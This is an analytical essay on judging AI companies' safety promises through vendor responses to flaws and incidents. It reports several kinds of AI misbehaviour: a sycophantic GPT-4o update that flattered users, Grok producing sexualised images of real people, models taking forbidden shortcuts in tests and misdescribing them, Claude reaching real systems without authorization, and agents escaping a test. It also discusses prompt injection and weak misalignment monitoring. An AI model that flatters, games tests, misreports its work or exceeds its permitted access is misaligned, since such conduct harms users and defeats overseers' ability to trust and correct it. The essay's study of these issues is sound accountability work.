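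Many reports also lead to no repair. In the first year that Google's bounty covered generative AI, the company received more than 140 such reports, and about one in six led to a product change. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes that rate as similar to that of its wider programme. The other reports presumably included mistakes, duplicates and real flaws that Google decided to accept, but the company doesn't give the proportions. A report that leads to no change is therefore normal and proves little until someone shows that the flaw was real.

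### Comparing response times

When a flaw is real, outsiders can compare how long each vendor took to reply and to fix it, how the public found out, and whether users were exposed by default.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw that let hidden instructions leak data through the system computers use to look up web addresses. Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 May 2025, four days before he wrote to Windsurf. Anthropic quickly rated it high severity, reported a fix on 6 June and distributed the fix by automatic update.

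Cursor, a company that makes a popular coding tool, was much slower. In December 2025, Mindgard told it privately that opening a software project could silently run an attacker's code. Cursor did not reply publicly until after Mindgard published the unpatched flaw more than six months later, according to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*. It then said that users share responsibility for security.

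| Flaw | Time to acknowledge | Time to fix | Public notice | Exposed by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, address lookups | "Quickly" | 11 days | Entry in a public catalogue of flaws | Yes, the commands needed no approval |
| Antigravity, file search | Same day | 52 days | Finder's post, 51 days after the fix | Yes, even in Secure Mode |
| Antigravity, start-up program | 1 day | Not fixed after 6 days, when the finder published | Finder's post | Yes, in every mode |
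| Windsurf, data theft | A few days | Tenable still asking after 132 days | Finder's posts | Yes, the web tool needed no approval |
| Cursor, opening a project | No public reply for over six months | Not fixed after six months | Finder's post | Yes, on opening a project |

Google's 52 days compare poorly with Anthropic's 11 but well with the records of Windsurf and Cursor. Five flaws are far too few to rank companies, though, and they aren't a random sample, because researchers choose what to examine and probably write more often about vendors that ignored them.

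Popular products also attract more researchers. Suppose two products are equally insecure, and researchers find one flaw for every 100 hours of work. If they spend 2,000 hours on the popular product and 200 on the obscure one, they will report about 20 flaws in the first and 2 in the second. A simple count would make the popular product look ten times worse. Nobody publishes the hours, so outsiders can't correct for this properly.

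Vendors that disclose flaws look worse for a similar reason. Anthropic's catalogue entry and Google's list of known issues both gave critics something to cite. A company with no reporting channel may have no dated reports to answer for, and one that fixes flaws quietly leaves little record of them. Anthropic published a catalogue entry for the flaw that Rehberger reported, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports Guan's complaint that the company later fixed another Claude Code flaw without public notice.

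Average repair times can mislead too. If the average includes only repaired flaws, a vendor that fixes easy problems in a week and never fixes the hard ones would look fast. It is better to count an open flaw as having lasted at least until the last date someone confirmed it was still open.

How Anthropic compares with its competitors depends heavily on which flaw an outsider picks. Anthropic fixed the Claude Code leak in 11 days, but the upload route in Claude's chat service was still open 144 days after Rehberger reported it. Rehberger reported both flaws in the same year, and the gap between them is larger than the gap between Anthropic's 11 days and Google's 52. To fix the Claude Code leak, Anthropic only had to shorten the list of approved commands. The upload route was harder to fix, which may explain some of the delay, but Anthropic also mishandled that report at first.

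## When the known flaw is harmful behaviour by the model

Cowork and Antigravity leaked data only when an attacker had planted instructions for them to read. A model can also do harm without an attacker. A chatbot may encourage a user's rash decision, or an image tool may digitally undress a stranger in a photograph at a user's request. An outsider can still ask what the company promised, what it knew and what it could have done, but the answers are harder to establish.

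One difficulty is rating severity. Security engineers usually score software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which takes into account how easily an attacker can use a flaw and what it exposes. They often disagree about a score, but they use the same scale. There is no agreed scale for a chatbot that tells its users what they want to hear. It might give most of them a few silly compliments but encourage someone in a mental health crisis to stop treatment.

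A model can also give a harmful answer to one user and a sensible one to the next, even if both type the same words. A short test can easily miss a flaw that appears only some of the time. If a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations, a tester who holds 50 conversations has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). Some companies exclude such behaviour from their bug bounties, partly because it doesn't reproduce reliably, so outsiders may lack the dated reports that helped with Cowork.

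Users may even like the harmful behaviour. They complain when someone steals their files, but they may reward a chatbot for flattering them, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users, and it finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

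The company traced the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

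Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch said that this one "felt" slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model despite these concerns because the test results were positive, and later called this "the wrong call".

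The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same signal it had just added to the training. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such a test whether its answers have become more helpful or only more flattering.

OpenAI knew about sycophancy as a general risk. Its staff had discussed it in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have known before the launch that this update was much more sycophantic than the last one, so accusing it of knowingly releasing a sycophantic model goes too far. Even without evidence from its own product, though, OpenAI should have foreseen the failure, because it was rewarding the model for pleasing people and had no test for sycophancy in its release process.

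That gap is stronger evidence about OpenAI's promises than the testers' vague unease. The company had told the public how its models should behave, but the safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI could release an update without showing that it met the Model Spec on sycophancy.

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the update for about five days, and OpenAI clearly knew about the problem for about two of them. Even two days is a long time for a product this popular.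 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

Two days is much shorter than the 11 days Anthropic took to repair the leak in Claude Code, but OpenAI had an easier job because it had a working older version ready and lost little by going back to it. The speed shows that OpenAI was watching and willing to reverse a decision in public, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a repair meant giving up a popular feature.

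OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even small updates with an explanation of their known limitations. Outsiders can easily check those announcements, but they rarely learn when a company has blocked a launch. One exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

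### Grok and photographs of real people

The second case, which is much worse, involves Grok, the chatbot of xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Grok is built into the social network X, and in late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have it alter photographs of real people with simple text requests. They could do this just by tagging Grok's account in a reply to someone else's picture. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes users having Grok undress children and put them in sexualised positions.

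The companies' rules forbade some of this. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that X had a stated "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation and that xAI's policies also prohibited it. But xAI had also given Grok's image tools a "spicy mode" for explicit content, which *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes as a marketing point for the company. Once xAI allowed explicit images, its safeguards had to distinguish real people from invented ones, and adults from children, every time.

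The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had generated. They estimated from this sample that users created and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children, an average of one every 41 seconds.

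Vergnolle writes that there were "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is an estimate, not a minimum. It implies that the researchers found about 100 such images in their sample. With a sample of that size, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500, even if they classified every picture correctly. It's also impossible to tell from a picture whether an adult in it agreed to it, so some of the 3 million may not have been abusive. These uncertainties don't change the conclusion much, because even the low end of the range is terrible.

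The estimate is also an example of why a failure rate means little without a measure of severity. The images of children were about 0.5% of the total, a rate that might be acceptable for swearing but not for these images.

### What xAI knew

The evidence of earlier warnings is suggestive but incomplete. Oregon, which sued the companies behind Grok and X in November 2026, says that from 2025 onwards xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for such reports. Fewer than 13,500 were initially actionable, because the rest lacked information investigators needed. Combined reports from xAI and X rose 88%, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026.

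Each report shows that xAI suspected exploitation on a particular date, which makes it hard for the company to argue that it didn't know people would try to misuse its products this way. But the reports concern suspected exploitation in general, which can include uploaded material, so the totals don't show how many images Grok made. The January increase could also partly reflect better detection.

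The stronger argument is that the harm was foreseeable. xAI had a tool that could edit photographs of people, it let its image tools produce explicit content, and it put Grok on a network full of photographs of people who hadn't agreed to such edits. Anyone planning the release should have asked what would happen when users combined these things. Oregon alleges that xAI did too little testing before release, lacked adequate filters on requests and images, and didn't arrange independent evaluations. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

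In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield goes further, alleging that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place". The allegation may turn out to be right, but nothing public so far seems to show that anyone showed xAI, before the flood of images began, that Grok could undress real people. A court may see internal records that settle the question.

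There is much less doubt that the company knew from early January how people were using Grok. Musk promised "consequences" for people who made illegal content with it, and on 9 January the company limited Grok's image editing to paying subscribers, as CalMatters (2026) reported. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The company therefore kept the tool available to paying subscribers for at least five days after it clearly knew about the misuse.

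This is the hardest part of the case to excuse, because xAI could have switched off the editing of people's photographs for everyone while it built better filters. Unlike eliminating prompt injection, that didn't require solving a research problem. Honest users would have lost a convenient feature for a week or so. Limiting the feature to subscribers probably reduced the number of images and may have made abusers easier to identify, but it didn't protect the people whose photographs subscribers could still edit.

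The company says that "bad actors" broke its terms of service and worked "aggressively" to get round its safeguards, and that it promptly tightened its protections when some succeeded. In its November statement to Silverman, it also said that it screens every request before generating an image, checks every image afterwards, and reports offenders to the police. Some users surely did work around the safeguards, but a short public request under someone's photograph isn't an elaborate attack, and it is hard to attribute an estimated 3 million images in 11 days to a few determined abusers. The screening may have improved since January, in which case both the company's statement and Oregon's allegation about inadequate filters could be true.

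It's unclear how well the January restrictions worked. Oregon points to later tests in which Grok still produced sexualised images in some circumstances. The Criterion AI, a firm that sells expert-witness services, repeats a Reuters finding that Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts involving real people. The firm gives no date for those tests, so the figure can't show whether the restrictions failed.

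### What the authorities have done

Almost eleven months after the first investigations, no authority in the table appears to have made a final finding against the companies.

| Authority | Action | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|
| California | Opened an investigation; ordered xAI to stop on 16 January and to report its steps within five days | In February, still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped |
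| Britain | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | Narrowed on 14 October; no finding yet |
| European Union | The European Commission is investigating X | No decision as of 3 December |
| Oregon and Virginia | Sued the companies behind Grok and X on 23 November | Awaiting trial or another outcome |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acknowledged the first restrictions but sent his letter anyway, according to San Jose Inside's *CA Orders Elon Musk’s AI Firm to Immediately Stop Sharing Sexual Deepfakes*. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that he was still in discussions with the company a month later. California doesn't appear to have announced a lawsuit or a settlement since.

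A group of attorneys general also asked xAI how it would let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, from the D.C. Attorney General's Office. The request was sensible because such a setting would give the people in the pictures a choice. The default would matter a lot, as it did with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, because most people would never find the setting.

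The British regulator, Ofcom, is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risk of illegal images spreading on its network. The investigation excludes xAI because the law limits Ofcom's power over images that a standalone chatbot creates, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). In February, Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would use their own accounts to examine X and Grok (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

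In October, Ofcom set aside for now its assessment of X's duties to protect children from harmful material, so that it could concentrate on illegal content. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (Ofcom, 2026) explains that Ofcom had found gaps in X's age checks for pornography and that X fixed them immediately. These gaps weren't directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom made no finding on the duties it set aside, so X can't cite the decision as clearing it. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

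The European case depends partly on X's own risk reports. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues convincingly that Grok was either part of X's service or closely related to it, so X should have assessed it. But the missing assessment doesn't show whether X's staff saw the danger and left it out or never looked for it.

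### System cards as evidence of knowledge

For some models, the developer has published evidence that it knew of a flaw before release. Outsiders couldn't get that evidence for Cowork or Grok. The evidence is in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. If a developer lists a failing in the card it publishes at launch, it had measured that failing before release.

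Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, for instance, includes success rates for attacks using hidden instructions, so Anthropic can't later claim it didn't know that the model sometimes follows such instructions. OpenAI's February card for GPT-5.3-Codex is even stronger evidence, because it records both the jailbreaks that testers found and OpenAI's decision to release the model anyway.

But shipping a model with a measured flaw can still leave users safer. In Anthropic's tests, hidden instructions worked on Opus 5 less than half as often as on the older Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had held Opus 5 back until the rate reached zero, its customers would have kept using the more vulnerable model. The rate for the model being replaced is often as important as the rate for the new one.

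A card is also limited to what the developer chose to test. If OpenAI had published one with the April 2025 update, it would have contained no figure for sycophancy, because the release process had no test for it. OpenAI published cards only for big launches and didn't actively announce this update. A card for the underlying model may also contain little about a product that gives the model new tools, such as Grok's ability to answer under strangers' photographs.

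Tests by outsiders can fill some of the gaps. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute took forbidden shortcuts. When asked afterwards, the models described the shortcuts as wrong less than half the time. The institute counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or the rules explicitly prohibit it. It treats its results as lower bounds because the AI system it uses to spot cheating may miss some. An outside test published after a release can't prove what the developer knew at the time, but it does put the developer on public notice.

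Figures from different testers shouldn't be ranked together, because two developers could publish very different rates if one looked harder. NIST, the American standards agency, found cheating in records of its own earlier tests, but warns that its counts reflect what its tool detected and aren't an absolute claim about any model.

### Whether candour should count against a company

Companies could fairly object that such criticism gives them a reason to publish less. Outsiders know about the doubts of OpenAI's testers only because OpenAI disclosed them. If the company had said only that an update had gone wrong, its critics would have had a much weaker case. Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. If critics use every such admission against the company that made it, a cautious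 lawyer will advise the next company to test for fewer things or keep the results private.

This is a serious objection. Someone who judged companies only by the failings they admit would rank X above OpenAI, given X's "low risk" rating and its silence about Grok. More than half of the safety entries in Staufer and colleagues' index of AI agents were already blank, and it would be bad to add more.

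But the objection only defends publishing and doesn't excuse releasing the product. OpenAI deserves credit for explaining how it came to overrule its testers, but it is still responsible for overruling them. The fairest approach is to judge the release as if the facts had leaked, then separately credit the company for volunteering them. If a company publishes nothing about a behaviour that its competitors routinely measure, that should count against it, because it either hasn't looked or hasn't told its customers what it found.

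Publishing a failing also may not reach the people it affects. Few ChatGPT users read system cards, and the people in the photographs that Grok altered may never have used Grok. A disclosure helps users most when the company also explains the risk plainly inside the product, limits the feature until the failure rate falls, or reports the same test for the next model so that everyone can see whether it improved.

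## Judging credibility from the evidence

A company that would never delay a launch for safety can promise to put safety first as easily as one that would. Economists call statements like this cheap talk because making them has no direct consequences for the speaker. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how much a listener can learn from them. In their main example, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener to act as if it were higher by some fixed amount. The sender can convey roughly where the number lies, but the message gets vaguer as the two sides' interests diverge. Once the fixed amount reaches a quarter, the listener learns nothing. An AI company knows more about its product's risks than its customers do and nearly always wants the product to look safe, so its general assurances shouldn't change anyone's mind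 much.

Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how people can convey information by paying for something. In his example, education reveals which workers are more productive, even if it teaches them nothing. Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, the more productive workers will get the education because they spend 0.75 to gain 1. The less productive workers won't, because they would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain.

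A costly signal of safety is an act that a company without the professed commitment would be unlikely to pay for. Expense alone isn't informative. For example, a company that cared only about sales might also spend heavily on a safety advertisement.

### How much one flaw should change an estimate

The likelihood ratio measures how informative a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of the evidence if the commitment binds the company, divided by its probability if the commitment doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds that the commitment binds:

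new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The probabilities in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Each row starts again from a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) that the commitment binds.

| Evidence | Probability if it binds | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw of a kind all vendors ship | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 40% |
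| A reported, cheaply fixed flaw left open at launch | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 20% |
| A costly act for safety | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 80% |

A common flaw is only weak evidence against a company's safety commitments because careful companies ship such flaws too. The reported flaw is stronger evidence because a company that took its promise seriously would usually have made an easy repair before launch. If no repair existed, the evidence would be weaker, since even a careful company might have launched with the flaw.

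The second row assumes that the people launching the product knew about the report, but outsiders don't know whether Anthropic's Cowork team did. A critic might raise the 0.15 to 0.3 because even a well-meaning company can lose a report. The estimate would then fall only to 33%.

Readers who agree about what the reported flaw showed can still disagree about the company if they started with different estimates of its credibility. A reader who began at 80% would end at 50% after the flaw was reported, and one who began at 20% would end at about 6%.

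An act that requires a sacrifice from the company can offset the evidence from a flaw. If the estimate has fallen to 20%, the act in the last row brings it back to 50%, provided the act and the flaw are evidence about the same promise.

### Anthropic's list of costly acts

In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode by listing safety decisions that he said had been commercially costly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), sets out both men's lists. Amodei's includes support for California's SB 53, strict filters on biological questions, a delay to the company's Mythos model, a clash with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

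Some of these acts are better signals than others. Refusing Chinese customers gives up revenue, but it also earns goodwill in Washington, which a company with no interest in safety might want. The biological filters are stronger evidence because they probably turn away some legitimate researchers and do little to attract other customers. But a cynical company might still adopt them to avoid being blamed for an attack.

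Four of the nine items on Calvin's list have a similar problem. They concern Anthropic's chip team, its deals for $500 billion of computing power, and its use of computing power and Claude to speed up AI research. Amodei calls these ordinary business. They may be dangerous, but Anthropic would probably make such investments whether or not its safety promises bind it, because it believes it has to be at the frontier to influence the industry.

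Other items on Calvin's list are more informative, including the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei defends the two policy documents as necessary for flexibility but accepts that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

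### When incidents share a cause

A critic who multiplies the ratios for several incidents can quickly become too confident. Two incidents with a ratio of 0.25 each would lower the estimate from 50% to about 6%, but only if they were independent.

Suppose both incidents resulted from one missing check. Once the first has happened, the second is likely whatever the company's attitude, with a probability of perhaps 0.8 if the commitment binds and 0.9 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for the second incident is then 0.89, and the two incidents together lower the estimate only to 18%. Critics should treat the launch of Cowork and its wider release four days later this way because both involved the same flaw, although Anthropic had acknowledged the problem by the time of the wider release.

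Favourable evidence can overlap too. Amodei's support for SB 53, his support for export controls and his essay on AI policy may all be part of one political strategy. If so, counting them as three independent sacrifices would give Anthropic too much credit.

### Whether product flaws predict conduct on catastrophic risk

Some critics think a company that is careless with ordinary flaws will also be careless with catastrophic risks. Heidy Khlaaf doesn't say this outright, but her criticism of Anthropic suggests it. In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, she argues that the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. If its concern for safety is mostly marketing, there is little reason to expect it to take more care with greater dangers.

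The opposing argument is that the two kinds of risk involve different teams, promises and stakes. The engineers who approve an agent's network settings may have no role in tests for biological weapons. Anthropic's framework doesn't cover leaked files. A company with limited staff should spend more effort on preventing a pandemic than on protecting a spreadsheet. On this view, Anthropic's strict biological filters and its slow repair of the upload route are compatible.

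Suppose, again for illustration, that a reported flaw has lowered from 50% to 20% the chance that a company's product-security promise binds it. If the catastrophic-risk promise is unrelated, its chance of binding stays at 50%. If both promises bind or neither does, it drops to 20%. If they are partly related, the catastrophic-risk promise might have a 70% chance of binding when the security promise does and a 30% chance when it doesn't, which gives a new estimate of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38%. The disagreement is about how far apart the 70% and the 30% should be.

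Some evidence suggests that ordinary mistakes can undermine precautions against much larger risks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of its hacking ability. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude real access. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the incidents because it left out some transcripts. Staff found the omitted transcripts while assembling material for METR.

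According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked back the letter. That explanation supports the critics' point whatever the model's goals were, because a setup error is the sort of mistake that produces ordinary product flaws.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse in the protections that should have received the most care. From May 2025, Anthropic deployed models with filters that block help with biological weapons, but it didn't run those filters on its contractors' chats until April 2026. The danger was probably smaller because the chats weren't open to the general public. Still, the lapse makes it harder to argue that Anthropic is careless only where the stakes are low.

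These cases don't prove that product flaws predict catastrophic flaws. They come from one company that disclosed its own failures, and a company with no recorded product flaws might have made similar mistakes without finding them.

The reason the flaw stayed open also matters. An oversight would reflect less badly on Anthropic's motives than a deliberate decision, but it would be more worrying for the company's other promises. If Anthropic lost track of the report about Claude's upload route, it might also lose a report about a broken biological filter, whereas managers who understood the flaw and accepted it in a research preview might still refuse a much larger risk.

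To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare how companies handle product flaws and catastrophic risks. For the flaws, they could measure how often each company launched with a reported, fixable flaw and how long repairs took. For the risks, they could count missed tests and safeguards that failed or didn't run. If the companies that did badly on one also did badly on the other, the critics would have a much stronger case. Internal reviews could show whether the same managers or reporting systems were responsible for both.

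METR found only twelve companies with frontier safety policies, and with so few, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Companies also count and disclose failures differently. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Until they do, it seems reasonable to let a product flaw lower confidence in a company's catastrophic-risk promises somewhat, but less than it lowers confidence in its product security.

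### What the published scores measure

Two published assessments each cover many promises. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the 2023 White House commitments, using information the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for each of the 30 indicators on which its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately made each of the 480 judgments, agreed on 363 (75.6%), and settled the rest with their colleagues.

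The second is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June 2026, including the companies' answers to a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives the main grades, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores behind them, on a scale from 0 to 4.

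| Company | White House commitments | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01), for Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not included |
| Amazon | 67% | Not included |
| Meta | 67% | Fourth place |
| IBM | 53% | Not included |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each | Not included |
| Cohere | 43% | Not included |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | Not included |
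| Apple | 13% | Not included |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | Not signatories | F |

OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator on the White House commitments, 25 to 24. The two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the judgments, so that lead means little. The gap between the top four and Apple is much too large for such disagreement to explain.

Companies did badly on vulnerability reporting, averaging 34.4%. Each company was scored on only two indicators, so that average is 11 points out of a possible 32. Eight companies scored nothing, so three of the others earned both points and five earned one.

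A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence, so a silent company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good security reasons for not describing how it protects its model weights. Silence about bounties is more suspicious, because outsiders need to know about a bounty before they can respond to it.

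The White House scores also reward publication. Wang and colleagues point out that companies control their scores by choosing what to disclose. A company could earn points by writing better documents without changing its products. Some companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they didn't make models that produce either.

Some of the points are weak evidence that the promise changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers, so the likelihood ratio for that indicator is close to 1. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did. Outsiders need this information most, and the scores don't provide it.

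The Safety Index relies more on judgment. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the Future of Life Institute publishes only the average grades, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. One reviewer is the president of Encode, where Calvin works. The grades may still be right, but they are expert opinions rather than measurements. eWeek also notes that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

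The reviewers' comments are more useful than the rankings. The reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger limits. They also thought public reassurances from leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match those companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. No company scored above C− for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

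Neither scoring measures whether companies repair the flaws that outsiders report. Anthropic came first in the index even though the upload route in its chat service was still open months after Rehberger reported it. The index wasn't designed to assess this, so customers shouldn't treat a C+ as a grade for product security.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A decision that delays a product is better evidence than a published policy. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

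The decision fits what OpenAI had promised after the flattering GPT-4o update, which was to let problems such as deception block a launch.

OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout was costly, but a company without a safety commitment might have made it too, because an agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. OpenAI was also under scrutiny because its agents had escaped from a test in July and broken into Hugging Face. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker's refusal to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He thought OpenAI was right but found it "peculiar that we even debate this".

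If the probability of shelving the model was 0.5 for a company whose commitment binds it and 0.25 for one whose commitment doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 2. That would raise the estimated probability that the commitment is binding from 50% to 67%, a smaller increase than in the earlier table. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving the earlier one may have delayed OpenAI by only a month or two.

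OpenAI also set the standard and decided whether the model met it. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but told the Science Media Centre that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily fix the cause. OpenAI would provide stronger evidence by publishing the results that led it to shelve the model, along with its successor's results on tests it hadn't been trained to pass.

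### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. METR assessed that risk in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

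If the risk is low because the models are limited, it would be low whether or not Anthropic's commitments bind the company. The low rating is therefore good news for the public but very little evidence about Anthropic's character.

The rest of the review counts against the company. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had read an internal version of the report, whose additional examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

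Anthropic deserves some credit for the review. It could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions. A company that only wanted to look safe would have been more tempted to block such a review. However, outsiders may never learn about the reviews that a company vetoes.

In May, METR (2026) found similar weaknesses in the section of Anthropic's February report on whether Claude could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

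In November, METR published two further assessments for which Anthropic had given it extensive access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set in advance. If so, the company may have been slow to recognize that it had reached that threshold.

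METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is harder for outsiders to use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but a company with embarrassing results could give it too. METR could disclose the redactions and freely state its main conclusions about risk. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgment without seeing most of that evidence, which is still better than trusting Anthropic alone.

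### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

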